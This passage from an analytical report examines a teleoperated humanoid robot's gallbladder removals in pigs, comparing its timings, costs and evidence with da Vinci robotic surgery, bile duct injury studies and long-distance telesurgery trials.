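| Holding and cleaning the camera, retracting tissue, adjusting instruments | Human assistant, with a second humanoid holding the camera and retracting briefly in the first operation |
| Dissecting around the duct and artery | Console surgeon, through the humanoid |
| Closing the duct and artery | People, with ordinary keyhole tools |
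| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | Console surgeon, through the humanoid |
| Taking the gallbladder out of the body | Not reported |

During clipping, the team moved one of the humanoid's arms out of the way to make room for the clip applier and left the rest of the set-up in place. The humanoid has a practical advantage here because it only holds the instruments. The arms of a da Vinci attach to the ports, so staff have to dock the machine before surgery and undock it to move it away.

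The robot did not clip the duct and artery, which is one of the most dangerous steps, so the operations did not test whether a humanoid can apply a clip safely. A clip on the wrong duct can cause a life-changing injury, and closing the duct or artery badly can lead to a bile leak or heavy bleeding. The surgeon did use the humanoid for the dissection that exposes these structures, which is at least as important for not clipping the wrong duct.

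### The first and second operations

In the first operation, the surgeon dissected for nearly 16 minutes to obtain the critical view of safety, the exposure of the duct and artery required before cutting them. Freeing the gallbladder took another 32 minutes, more than half of the active console time. Liang and colleagues report no major complications and do not mention any minor ones.

The second operation was faster at every stage. The surgeon reached the critical view after just over 6 minutes of dissection and freed the gallbladder in 23 minutes. But this time a small amount of bile spilled, and the liver bed, the surface the surgeon peels the gallbladder from, bled. The team dealt with both using suction and electrocautery, which seals tissue with heat from an electric current.

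| Measure | First operation | Second operation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active console time, as published | 56:15 | 31:59 | −43% |
| Starting the robot to starting dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 | −51% |
| Starting dissection to critical view | 15:42 | 6:19 | −60% |
| Critical view to end of clipping by hand | 4:04 | 3:19 | −18% |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 | −28% |
| Robot deployments | 8 | 4 | −4 |
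| Pauses over 3 minutes | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Pauses under 1 minute | 7 | 4 | −3 |

Times are in minutes and seconds. A deployment is an episode in which the team recalibrated the robot or moved it relative to the ports.

Bile spills and bleeding from the liver bed also happen in ordinary gallbladder removals, and a pig's gallbladder is particularly hard to peel off. The complications are not clear evidence for or against the robot, because Liang and colleagues do not explain what caused them. The surgeon might have slipped, the instrument might have moved unexpectedly, or this pig's gallbladder might have been attached unusually firmly. The surgeon also freed this gallbladder about 9 minutes faster than the first, and might have been less careful as a result.

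Liang and colleagues report only complications that occurred during the operations. They do not describe any recovery or follow-up, so their results cannot rule out problems that take days to appear, such as infection, a slow bile leak, or heat damage to the main bile duct.

### Problems with the published timings

Liang and colleagues define active console time as the time the surgeon spent directly moving instruments through the humanoid. The published total for the first operation, 56:15, equals the sum of all four stages, including 4:04 for clipping, which people did by hand. Without clipping, the stages total 52:11.

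In the second operation, the four stages add up to 34:58, about three minutes more than the published 31:59. Without the clipping, they add up to 31:39, only 20 seconds less than the published figure. Most likely, the team counted the clipping in the first operation's total but not in the second's, and there is a small error somewhere else. The time fell by 38% if the clipping is counted in both operations, or by 39% if it is counted in neither. The published totals give a 43% drop, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

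The counts of deployments and pauses are harder to reconcile. According to Liang and colleagues, redeploying the robot or exchanging an instrument typically took at least three minutes and counted as a major pause. The second operation had four deployments and three major pauses, which is consistent if the first deployment was the initial set-up. The first operation had eight deployments but only two major pauses, so even without the initial set-up, five redeployments have no matching major pause. They may have been unusually quick, or the team may have carried out several during one long pause. The categories also exclude a two-minute pause, which is too long to be minor and too short to be major.

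The team deployed the robot half as many times in the second operation, but much of that drop came from the operation being shorter. They deployed it once for every 7 minutes of active console time in the first operation and once for every 8 or 9 minutes in the second, depending on which total is right. The American College of Surgeons describes the recalibration as "occasional", which understates how often the team had to stop.

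The biggest omission is the total time from the first incision to the end of surgery. Adding the times for the four stages and three minutes for each major pause gives at least 62 minutes for the first operation and 44 for the second. The actual totals must be higher because these minimums leave out port placement, the initial set-up and shorter pauses. The major pauses may also have lasted much longer than three minutes.

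UC San Diego acknowledges that the procedures took "much longer" than they would with existing surgical robots, and attributes this to repeated recalibration. It also states that robotic keyhole surgery now takes 30 minutes, compared with six hours for the first such operation. The surgeon's active time in the second pig was already close to 30 minutes, so most of the extra time probably went on set-up and interruptions. Engineers may be able to shorten the interruptions without making the arms move faster. But a patient would remain under anaesthetic during them, so the surgeon's active time is a poor measure of how long surgery with a humanoid takes.

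Liang and colleagues argue that the short pauses are a normal part of surgery rather than a weakness of the robot. This is reasonable, because assistants in any keyhole operation have to stop to clean the camera. The researchers accept that the long pauses are disruptive and must become less so before the system can be used in a hospital.

They also conclude that the surgeon's rapid work during the active periods highlights the system's fidelity and precise instrument control. Speed is weak evidence of precision, because a surgeon can dissect quickly and roughly. Obtaining the critical view twice is better evidence, since the surgeon had to clear tissue from around a narrow duct and artery without cutting either. But Liang and colleagues do not report measurements of force or tissue damage, or scoring of the surgical video by independent experts. They also did not operate on comparable pigs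 with a da Vinci or with hand-held tools.

### What the surgical team thought of the robot

After the operations, four people filled in a survey. One had set up the robot, two had assisted at the bedside and one had worked at the console. Each rated only the tasks they had done, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and all four rated the system's overall readiness for clinical use.

| Question | Respondents | Effectiveness or quality | Clinical readiness |
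|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, port placement and docking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Inserting and attaching tools at the bedside | 1 | 3 | – |
| Assisting at the bedside | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Comfort while assisting | 2 | 3 | – |
| Operating from the console | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| How intuitive the console was | 1 | 4 | – |
| How faithfully the instruments followed the surgeon | 1 | 3 | – |
| Overall | 4 | – | 2.5 |

The overall score of 2.5 is below the scale's midpoint of 3. It reflects the opinions of only four people, all of whom had worked on the experiment and some of whom may be co-authors of the paper. They had reasons to be generous, which makes their lukewarm ratings more convincing.

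Liang and colleagues write that the humanoid allowed a level of instrument fidelity "seldom observed in early-stage robotic systems". But the only person who rated from the console how faithfully the instruments followed the surgeon gave a score of 3 out of 5.

In written comments, respondents said the robot dissected smoothly as long as the surgeon stayed within its limits. But because it lacked strength and had restricted reach, the team had to reposition it often and the surgeon had to be especially vigilant. Respondents noted that this happened even though gallbladder removal takes place in a fairly small area. An operation that ranges across the abdomen, such as removing part of the bowel, would probably require still more repositioning.

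The robot also overheated at times, which interrupted the work. Liang and colleagues do not report which parts overheated or how long the team had to wait. Holding a pose against gravity or pulling on tissue makes a robot's motors work continuously, so overheating could become a more serious problem in longer operations.

Respondents liked the robot's small size, the console, and how well the software matched the pivot point to the port. They wanted a greater range of motion, quicker instrument changes, and compatibility with more standard keyhole tools. They considered the long pauses a major limitation that the team must address before operating on people.

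The surgeons' comments to journalists were similar but more favourable. Liu told Cockerill that the experience resembled the early days of robotic surgery, with colliding instruments, delay and "a need for constant repositioning". Broderick told Cockerill that the humanoid felt very similar to commercial surgical robots apart from noticeable delay and recalibration. Broderick also told ABC News that the robot fitted where a human assistant would normally stand, without the crowding a traditional surgical robot causes.

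Cockerill also reports that both surgeons thought the humanoid improved precision and reduced fatigue, much as existing surgical robots do. The practice-box results partly support this, because participants made fewer errors with the humanoid than with hand-held wristed instruments, and the senior surgeons found it less demanding. But participants had little practice with the wristed instruments, and the tests did not include the straight instruments that most keyhole surgeons use. In the pig operations, the surgeon also had to be extra vigilant because of the robot's limits.

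### Gloves instead of sterile drapes

The team put gloves over the robot's arms to maintain sterility. This would not be enough for surgery on a person. Staff normally use an autoclave, which sterilises with pressurised steam, for anything that touches the operative field, and cover the rest of the equipment with sterile drapes. Liang and colleagues note that no current commercial humanoid has parts that can go in an autoclave.

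Covering the whole robot with drapes is difficult. The head camera has to see the port markers, so an opaque drape over the head would block it, and a tight drape on the arms could affect their movement and calibration. Liang and colleagues suggest transparent drapes as a possible solution, but would still have to check that the plastic did not distort the camera's picture. Drapes could also trap heat and worsen the robot's existing overheating.

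Dedicated surgical robots avoid much of this problem because manufacturers design them to take fitted drapes. A hospital humanoid that also fetched tools and cleaned the room, as the San Diego team imagines, would need careful cleaning and fresh covers before it went near a patient.

### Conflicting accounts of the operations

UC San Diego's announcement says two humanoids performed the second operation, but according to the paper, a second humanoid appeared only briefly, during the first operation. ABC News and the American College of Surgeons repeated the university's version. The Next Web described the second operation as harder than the first, with two robots handling the keyhole tools together.

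The paper is more likely to be right. It gives much more detail, and its authors would have had good reason to highlight a complete operation by two humanoids if they had done one. Cockerill, who interviewed Liu and Broderick, also describes the second robot as a brief addition. Shi reports that it controlled the camera and retracted tissue, which fits the paper, but does not mention how briefly it was involved. The university's photographs of two robots side by side do not settle the question, because a photographer could have taken them during that time.

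The team hopes to help hospitals that are short of staff. But according to the paper, each operation needed a surgeon at the console, a surgeon or fellow at the bedside, and engineers to keep the robot working. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that humanoids reduce the number of skilled people required. If two humanoids had done a whole operation, that would have suggested that a robot could replace the bedside assistant.

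The paper does not name the console surgeon, and other accounts differ on whether it was Liu or Broderick. The caption on the university's console photograph now names Broderick. *Humanoid robot team shows promise for surgery*, Healthcare in Europe's reprint of the university's release dated 10 July, also has a console photograph but names the surgeon as Liu. If the photograph is the same, the university probably corrected the caption later. Cockerill's article of 22 July also names Broderick as the surgeon who operated on the pigs, so Broderick is more likely.

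If Shi is right that two surgeons were at the controls, it would be harder to attribute the faster second operation to one surgeon's practice. But Shi may have counted the bedside surgeon, or the person who briefly controlled the second robot.

Some coverage was wrong. The headline of Curl's *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (2026) contradicts the line beneath it, which says that skilled surgeons controlled the robots. At least two doctors were present, one at the console beside the operating table and another surgeon or fellow assisting at the bedside. Fox News reported that the robots helped place the clips. The paper describes the clipping as manual, though the robot's remaining arm may have held tissue while a person applied the clips.

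### How much two successes can show

The two completed operations prove that a surgeon can remove a live pig's gallbladder through a humanoid robot, with people doing the clipping and most of the assisting, though one operation would have been enough. Yip's statement to ABC News that the team had shown it is "possible" to do real procedures this way is fair.

They reveal very little about how often such an operation would fail. Suppose each operation has the same chance of failure, p, and that one result does not affect the other. The chance that both succeed is then (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at the one-sided 95% confidence level:

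(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 78%, though this does not mean that it probably is. A system that failed in 78% of operations would still succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty, and one that failed half the time would do so one time in four. The calculation assumes the two pigs were the only attempts and counts any completed operation as a success, including the one with the bile spill.

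More operations would lower this limit quickly at first and then slowly:

| Successful operations in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 998 | 0.3% |

The last row corresponds to the rate of bile duct injury in people, about 3 in every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A team would need nearly 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury to show, from operations alone, that a humanoid causes them no more often than that. No early animal study could do this or should be expected to. But the American College of Surgeons goes too far in concluding that the findings demonstrate the precision required for complex keyhole procedures. One senior surgeon did both operations, which were of the same common type and on healthy animals.

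It is also impossible to tell why the second operation was faster. The surgeon had more practice by then, and one survey respondent noticed that the system performed better. The engineers may have positioned the robot more accurately from the start. The second pig may have had easier anatomy, or a more experienced assistant may have been at the bedside. Trying out the second humanoid might have slowed the first operation.

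People did the clipping by hand in both operations, yet it was 18% faster in the second. Better control of the humanoid cannot explain most of that, so the animal or the team's familiarity with the procedure probably made some difference. The dissection leading to the critical view was 60% faster, which suggests that practice with the robot also helped, but anatomy affects dissection more than clipping. To separate these explanations, the team would have to operate on more pigs, ideally with the same surgeon switching between the humanoid and a da Vinci in random order.

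## Hospital evidence on dedicated surgical robots and the case for humanoids

Liang and colleagues in San Diego expect humanoids to cost less and take up less space than a da Vinci, work with tools and rooms designed for people, and do other jobs between operations. Their case therefore does not require a humanoid to operate better than a da Vinci. Nobody has reported operating on a patient with a humanoid, so the evidence on these claims is indirect and comes from published prices, Intuitive's financial accounts and the records of about a million gallbladder removals.

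### The price of the robot and the cost of an operation

A basic G1 costs 85,000 yuan, or about $12,000, according to *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Li puts the price of a da Vinci at $1.5 million to $2.5 million, plus about $175,000 a year for maintenance. A hospital could buy well over 100 basic G1s for the price of one da Vinci.

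The team probably used a more expensive version. The basic G1 has five joints in each arm, but an arm needs at least six to hold a tool at any chosen position and angle, as the San Diego software requires. The robot is also only one part of a surgical system:

| Part | In the San Diego experiments | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Console | Research da Vinci hand controllers, a pedal, a headset and a computer | A console that has passed medical safety tests |
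| Instruments | Wristed hand-held tools on custom mounts | A full set, including a clip applier |
| Camera | A two-lens keyhole camera and, most of the time, a person to hold it | The same, or a second robot to hold it |
| Sterility | Gloves over the arms | Fitted drapes, and parts that staff can sterilise |
| Stability | A harness | Proof that the robot will not fall on the patient |
| Support | Engineers | A maintenance contract and trained staff |
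| Permission | Approval for animal research | Clearance from a medical device regulator |

Liang and colleagues concede that the humanoid's lower price may partly reflect differences in regulation, liability and commercialisation. A company that paid for safety testing, sterile parts and insurance would have to pass those costs on to hospitals.

Hospitals would still pay much of the cost of robotic surgery even if the robot were free. Intuitive (2026) reports revenue of $2.89 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which less than a quarter came from selling and leasing robots. Instruments and accessories accounted for 60%, and servicing for 16%. Hospitals have to keep buying instruments because each one can be used only a limited number of times.

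These accounts allow a rough estimate of how much a da Vinci adds to the cost of an operation. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, which is about 300 per machine.

| Cost | Basis | Per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $2 million, spread over ten years | $670 |
| Maintenance | $175,000 a year | $580 |
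| Instruments and accessories | $1.73 billion a quarter, at 10,000 procedures a day | $1,900 |
| Total | | $3,150 |

The ten-year life is an assumption. The daily rate comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) and includes Intuitive's lung-biopsy robots. A gallbladder removal may also need cheaper instruments than the average procedure. Still, the total is close to the difference at a single hospital centre, where a robotic gallbladder removal cost $8,870 and an ordinary keyhole one cost $5,771. Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023) cite these figures in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The match is partly luck, because hospital costs also include staff and operating room time.

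By this estimate, a robot that cost nothing to buy or maintain would save about $1,250 per operation, or 40% of the extra cost of using the da Vinci. Any further saving would have to come from cheaper instruments. Liang and colleagues do not give a price for the ArtiSential tools.

A slow robot could easily cancel the saving. If an operating room cost $40 a minute to run, 17 extra minutes would cost as much as the da Vinci's purchase price per operation. In the second pig's operation, the three long pauses alone took at least nine minutes.

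Intuitive also charges far more than its products cost to make. Making and servicing them took about a third of its revenue in the quarter. After paying for research, sales and administration, the company kept another third as operating profit. A competitor could therefore undercut it with a cheaper dedicated robot and would not need to build a humanoid.

### Size, rooms and tools

UC San Diego compares its 60-pound humanoid with dedicated systems that weigh about 1,800 pounds and usually require hospitals to refit their operating rooms. Li gives the G1's weight as 35 kg, or 77 pounds, but either figure is less than a twentieth of the dedicated systems' weight. The humanoid's figure excludes the console, and it would double if a second humanoid served as the assistant.

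Low weight matters most for transport, while floor space matters more inside an operating room. Liang and colleagues do not report measuring how much space the whole system occupies. They cite studies showing that robotic surgery often needs extra room and coordination because most operating rooms were designed for manual surgery. Their surgical team liked the humanoid's compactness, which is some evidence that it would be easier to fit into an operating room.

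Part of this advantage may disappear as the design improves. The G1's short reach was one of its main weaknesses in surgery, and Liang and colleagues propose trying human-sized humanoids, which would be heavier and bulkier. A light robot also has less mass to keep it steady when it pulls on tissue. The G1's base drifted during the pig operations, although the team does not explain why.

The claim that a humanoid can use ordinary tools is partly true. The G1 needed custom mounts to use its hand-held instruments, and many keyhole surgeons have never learned to use wristed tools of this kind. Yip's laboratory has since fitted the robot with da Vinci instruments instead. If that design proves better, hospitals would again have to buy specialised instruments.

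Liang and colleagues report that participants in the practice tasks found the humanoid's controls less intuitive than the da Vinci's. This conflicts with UC San Diego's suggestion that controlling a humanoid feels more natural, especially to people without training on dedicated systems. A hospital that switched to humanoids would still have to train its surgeons.

### One machine for many jobs

Liang and colleagues argue that using one machine for surgery, bedside care and deliveries could reduce how much equipment a poorer hospital has to buy and store. Yip told Oitzman that a humanoid is potentially good for many things "but an expert at nothing".

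The arguments from price and versatility partly weaken each other. If a surgical humanoid really cost $12,000, sharing it between surgery and cleaning would save little, because the hospital could buy one for each. Sharing would save much more at a price of, say, $500,000, but a hospital might then be reluctant to use its surgical robot to mop floors, since it could get dirty or damaged before the next operation.

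A better argument for versatility is that small hospitals may be short of staff. If nobody is free to hold a camera for an hour, a robot that could do this and several other jobs would be useful even if it did each of them slowly. The pig operations did not test this, and the robot's results on the earlier mannequin tasks were uneven.

### Bile duct injuries in robotic gallbladder removal

The da Vinci is a commercial success. By the end of 2025, surgeons had used it on more than 20 million patients, and Intuitive counted 11,710 installed machines on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Intuitive reports that general surgery in the US, which includes gallbladder removal, was a large part of the growth, with 18% more da Vinci procedures in 2025. These figures are evidence that hospitals and surgeons want the machine, but not that it makes a particular operation safer.

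The largest studies suggest that using a robot to remove the gallbladder may increase the risk of serious bile duct injury. Kalata and colleagues examined the records of 1,026,088 patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for older people, who had the operation between 2010 and 2019. They counted bile duct injuries that required surgeons to reconnect the duct to the gut within a year. After adjusting for age, illnesses and other differences, they found such injuries in 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of ordinary keyhole operations, or about one extra injury for every 200 robotic operations. Overall complication rates within 30 days were almost identical, at 20.5% and 20.6%.

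The two groups of patients differed before surgery. About 34% of the robotic operations were planned in advance, compared with 15% of the others, and inflamed gallbladders were less common in the robotic group. Both differences suggest that the robotic operations were easier, although patients in that group had slightly more long-term illnesses. Patient selection could bias the comparison in either direction, because a surgeon learning to use a robot may choose simple cases, while an experienced one may save it for difficult cases.

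To reduce this problem, Kalata and colleagues used instrumental variable analysis, which relies on something that affects which treatment patients get but should not otherwise affect their results. They used how often surgeons in a patient's region had used robots for this operation in the previous year. Suppose surgeons use a robot for 10% of gallbladder removals in one region and 1% in another. If patients and surgeons are otherwise alike, any difference in injury rates between the regions should come from the extra robotic operations. That difference would be tiny, so the method needs very large numbers of patients. For example, if robots raised the injury rate by 0.2 percentage points, the first region would have about 2 more injuries per 10,000 patients.

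In this analysis, the injury rates were closer, at 0.4% with the robot and 0.2% without it, or one extra injury for every 500 robotic operations. The robot no longer had a statistically significant effect on other complications. The results could still be misleading if regions that adopted robots quickly also differed in other ways that affect injuries, such as how surgeons choose patients for keyhole surgery.

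| Comparison | Injuries with a robot | Injuries with ordinary keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Kalata and colleagues, main analysis | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Kalata and colleagues, using regional differences | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Hospitals doing the most robotic gallbladder removals | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Hospitals doing the fewest | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Supporters of robotic surgery objected that surgeons might be using robots for more complex patients. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, tried to answer this by sorting Medicare patients into three groups by their risk of complications. In every group, bile duct injuries were about three times as common with robotic surgery as with laparoscopic surgery: 0.47% against 0.15% at low risk, 0.66% against 0.21% at medium risk, and 1.03% against 0.33% at high risk.

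This support is weaker than it looks. The two studies share several researchers and use largely overlapping Medicare records. The ratios for the three groups are also suspiciously similar, at 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, and their confidence intervals are as narrow as the one for all patients together. Separate estimates, each from a third of the patients, should have wider intervals. The statistical model probably estimated a single effect for the robot and applied it to every group, so the results do not show that the ratio is the same in easy and difficult cases. Mullens and colleagues also considered length of hospital stay when they built the risk score, and a bile duct injury can itself prolong a stay.

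### Surgeons' experience

Inexperience with the robot may explain much of the difference. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* reports that 87% of the surgeons in its records had done fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals. It estimates that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery.

The exact number is uncertain. The records cover 15,145 robotic operations by about 4,400 surgeons, an average of three to four each, so very few surgeons can have reached 300. The patients' average age was 73, which suggests that the records also leave out many operations on younger people. But the injury rate fell as surgeons gained experience, which fits the higher rates in hospitals that rarely did the operation with a robot.

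Studies of experienced surgeons report much lower injury rates. The review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* describes recent data on more than 4,000 robotic operations with major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%. At the Medicare rate of 0.72%, 4,500 operations would produce about 32 injuries, compared with four or five at 0.1%. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. Skill probably explains some of it, but these surgeons may also have had younger or healthier patients, and centres with good results are more likely to publish them. The review also cites a 2025 analysis of more than a million urgent operations that found no significant difference in injuries.

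Robots may have one real advantage in that surgeons switch to open surgery less often. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites large US databases suggesting that the odds of having to switch are about half as high with a robot. Fewer switches spare patients long incisions, but switching can be the safest response to confusing anatomy, so a lower rate is not automatically better. The evidence on pain and recovery is less clear. *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery in hepatobiliary procedures*, a review of liver and gallbladder surgery, found that some studies reported shorter hospital stays or less pain with robots, while others found no consistent difference.

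### What this means for a humanoid

The da Vinci is faster and more accurate than the humanoid, yet it has not shown a clear overall benefit over ordinary keyhole surgery for gallbladder removal. A humanoid that imitates it is therefore unlikely to improve patients' outcomes. Most bile duct injuries happen because surgeons misread the anatomy, and neither robot prevents this error.

Surgeons would also need time to learn to operate with a humanoid. If mastering it took 300 operations, the only surgeon at a small hospital that did 100 gallbladder removals a year would need three years. A surgeon already trained on a da Vinci might learn faster, but a hospital that can't afford a da Vinci is less likely to have a surgeon with that training.

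Robots may still help more in operations that need a lot of stitching in a confined space. Where patients would otherwise get no surgery, even a robot somewhat worse than a da Vinci could do a great deal of good. But if a trained surgeon has to stand at the bedside, as in San Diego, that surgeon could operate with ordinary keyhole tools for much less money. The argument that robots would improve access to surgery therefore depends on whether a distant surgeon can do the operation with less-skilled help at the bedside.

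### The comparison with early surgical robots

Liu expects the humanoid to improve as earlier surgical robots did, citing a fall in their operating time from six hours to 30 minutes. UC San Diego's announcement does not identify the six-hour operation or say whether the time includes setup, so the comparison is hard to check.

If the figure is right, the humanoid started well ahead, since the known parts of the longer pig operation add up to only about an hour. But the San Diego surgeons could draw on decades of other people's experience with robotic surgery, which the first surgeons to use a robot did not have. The fall in operating time also reflects both better machines and better-trained teams, so it does not predict how much faster a humanoid will get.

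Liu's other comparison, between nine months of development and several decades, does not fit Intuitive's history. In January 2026, Intuitive's chief executive said the company's work went back 30 years, and surgeons in Belgium removed a patient's gallbladder with one of its early robots in 1997. The "decades" must therefore include research done before the company existed, while the humanoid's nine months exclude such research.

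The da Vinci's history also suggests that a working robot can take a long time to become common. In 2010, ten years after US approval, surgeons used a robot in only 211 of the 147,341 gallbladder removals that Kalata and colleagues counted. By 2019 the share had risen to 5.2%.

### Smaller robots and robots without legs

Hospitals that want something smaller than a da Vinci have options besides a humanoid. CMR Surgical's Versius and Medtronic's Hugo have each arm on its own cart, so staff can move and arrange the arms one at a time. Virtual Incision's MIRA, a miniature surgical robot, weighs about 2 pounds (0.9 kg), a thirtieth of UC San Diego's figure for the G1. Neither weight includes the console.

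General-purpose robot arms are an even closer alternative to humanoids. Rodriguez and colleagues had already used an industrial arm in live pigs. Liang and colleagues object that such systems still need instruments made for robots, whereas a humanoid can hold tools made for people. But the San Diego robot used mounts rather than its fingers to hold its tools, and a similar mount could fix the same tools to an industrial arm.

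The legs contributed little during the operation. The robot stood in a harness, and staff had to correct its position repeatedly. Two arms on a heavy wheeled base might have drifted less, and the team could have chosen longer, stronger arms. Researchers could test what the humanoid shape adds by giving such a machine the same instruments, console and software, and having surgeons repeat the peg task on both robots.

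A pair of robotic arms on a self-driving cart could do much of the work of fetching supplies, cleaning up and then assisting at the table. Hospitals already have level floors, ramps and lifts because staff have to move beds and wheelchairs. Legs would be more useful on stairs or rough ground, such as the search and rescue sites that Yip mentions in UC San Diego's announcement. However, humanoids may become cheap because factories build them in large numbers for other work, and a specialised hospital machine might never sell enough to match their price. That is a reasonable argument for using a humanoid even if another shape would suit surgery better.

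### Approval, security and supply

A company would need regulators' permission to sell a humanoid for surgery. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices for particular uses. Liang and colleagues note that the agency has already cleared the ArtiSential tools, but the manufacturer designed them for a surgeon's hand. Attaching them to a robot creates new risks, such as a software error that moves the tip. The agency would probably want evidence on the whole system, including its sterility, its electrical safety and what happens when a part fails during an operation.

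A company can apply for clearance of a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A humanoid's developer might compare it to a da Vinci, but the legs, hand-held tools and software pivot would make the comparison harder to defend. Clinical trials might then be necessary. A humanoid that only fetched supplies would face much lower hurdles, and hospitals already use delivery robots. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Li that humanoids may take at least five to ten years to enter operating rooms, and that they are more likely to start by holding cameras and tissue than by acting as the lead surgeon.

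Unitree would probably have to cooperate. A Unitree spokesperson told Li that, if the surgery was real, humanoids had at least reached the precision needed to operate on pigs, which suggests that the company was not closely involved in the experiment. Ordinary customers may welcome frequent changes to a robot's motors and software, but in a surgical system each change could alter how the instruments move, and the developer would have to test it again.

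Some US hospitals may also hesitate to buy a robot made in China. A humanoid in an operating room has cameras, a network connection and control of the instruments, so a hacker might be able to record patients or interfere with an operation. Any networked surgical robot carries this risk. Hospitals can reduce it by isolating the robot's network, controlling software updates and having independent experts test its security. Buyers may still worry about a foreign government's influence over the manufacturer, especially if the robot is meant for military hospitals or the battlefield uses that Liu suggests.

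Trade disputes could raise the G1's price or cut off its spare parts, but dedicated robots have foreign supply chains too. Intuitive makes most of its instruments in Mexico and most of its endoscopes in Germany, imports some materials from China, and expects tariffs to cost it about 1% of its 2026 revenue. A developer worried about relying on Unitree could adapt the San Diego software to another company's humanoid, but would have to repeat much of the testing and might not find one as cheap as the G1.

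## Field trials of surgery over long distances

The pig operations did not test surgery over a distance, because the surgeon's console stood beside the operating table. Long-distance surgery is still central to the San Diego team's hopes for humanoids. UC San Diego's announcement lists remote communities, battlefields and search and rescue sites as places where they might operate. In it, Yip says that remotely operated and autonomous humanoids could bring critical surgery to patients who would otherwise go without. The evidence on whether long-distance surgery works comes from dedicated surgical robots, which surgeons have used to operate remotely since 2001.

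### The 2001 operation across the Atlantic

In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, France. They controlled ZEUS, an early dedicated surgical robot, over a reserved fibre-optic line, as Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues (2002) describe in *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery*. The operation took 54 minutes and had no complications. The woman went home after 48 hours.

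The delay stayed at 155 ms throughout. The network accounted for about half of this, and most of the rest came from encoding the video and converting signals. The robot's commands had priority on the line, and an identical second line was ready in case the first became congested. Two surgeons in Strasbourg were ready to stop the robot, according to CancerNetwork.

People in Strasbourg did much the same jobs as the bedside team in San Diego. They inflated the abdomen, placed the ports, set up the robot, exposed the tissue and applied the clips, while the surgeons in New York did the dissection. The surgeons worked from a telecommunications company's office because most hospitals had no suitable connection. Marescaux and colleagues estimated that renting such a connection would cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

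A Canadian programme that began in 2003 linked a teaching hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, with a smaller hospital in North Bay, about 400 km away. Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2021) report 22 operations in *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* reports 21, with no major complications during surgery and a round-trip delay of 135 to 140 ms. A signal in fibre takes about 4 ms to travel 400 km and back, so nearly all of that delay must have had causes other than distance.

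### Trials since 2023

The strongest evidence is *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at five Chinese hospitals. The trial assigned 72 patients to remote or local robotic surgery to remove the prostate or part of a kidney. Surgeons in Beijing operated on patients in four other cities, and surgeons in those cities operated on patients in Beijing. Nine patients withdrew before surgery because they lacked confidence in the Chinese-made robot or in telesurgery.

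All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The one failure happened before the patient was anaesthetised, when a piece of equipment crushed a cable. One patient in the remote group later had a heart attack, which Wang and colleagues did not consider directly related to the surgery.

Wang and colleagues conclude that telesurgery is not inferior to local surgery, meaning that its success rate is at most 10 percentage points lower, which is a wide margin. By the same calculation as for the two pigs, 32 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves, although they used criteria set in advance. Every surgeon had already done more than 500 robotic operations.

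The margin was reasonable for these hospitals because a failure would mainly have meant switching control to a surgeon at a second console in the patient's operating room. At a site without a surgeon, the same failure could kill the patient. The trial therefore supports telesurgery much more between well-staffed hospitals than at sites where nobody else can operate.

The evidence for surgery over longer distances comes from small series without a comparison group. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) reports five operations that a surgeon in Shanghai performed on patients in Kuwait. The local surgeon was to take over if the delay stayed above 300 ms for more than five minutes, the connection failed, the team suspected a cyber-attack, or the patient became unstable. Switching control between the two consoles took less than five seconds. If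 the robot broke down, the local surgeon could use a da Vinci robot or operate by hand.

Some telesurgery covers much shorter distances. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes how a surgeon about 20 km away removed a woman's womb at a Belgian hospital and reported a slightly reduced sense of control. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that the first telesurgery between two US hospitals took place in Florida in October 2026. The operation was part of a study, authorised by the Food and Drug Administration, that had already included nearly a dozen procedures between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, more than 7,000 miles (11,000 km) apart.

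| Route | Distance | Patients | Average delay | Complications | Rescue arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | About 7,000 km | 1 | 155 ms | None | Second line, two surgeons on site |
| Beijing and four Chinese cities, 2023–24 | 1,000–2,800 km | 32 | 20–48 ms, network only | One heart attack | Second line, surgeon and console on site |
| Shanghai to Kuwait, 2024–25 | 6,935 km | 5 | 167 ms | None | Second line, surgeon and console on site |
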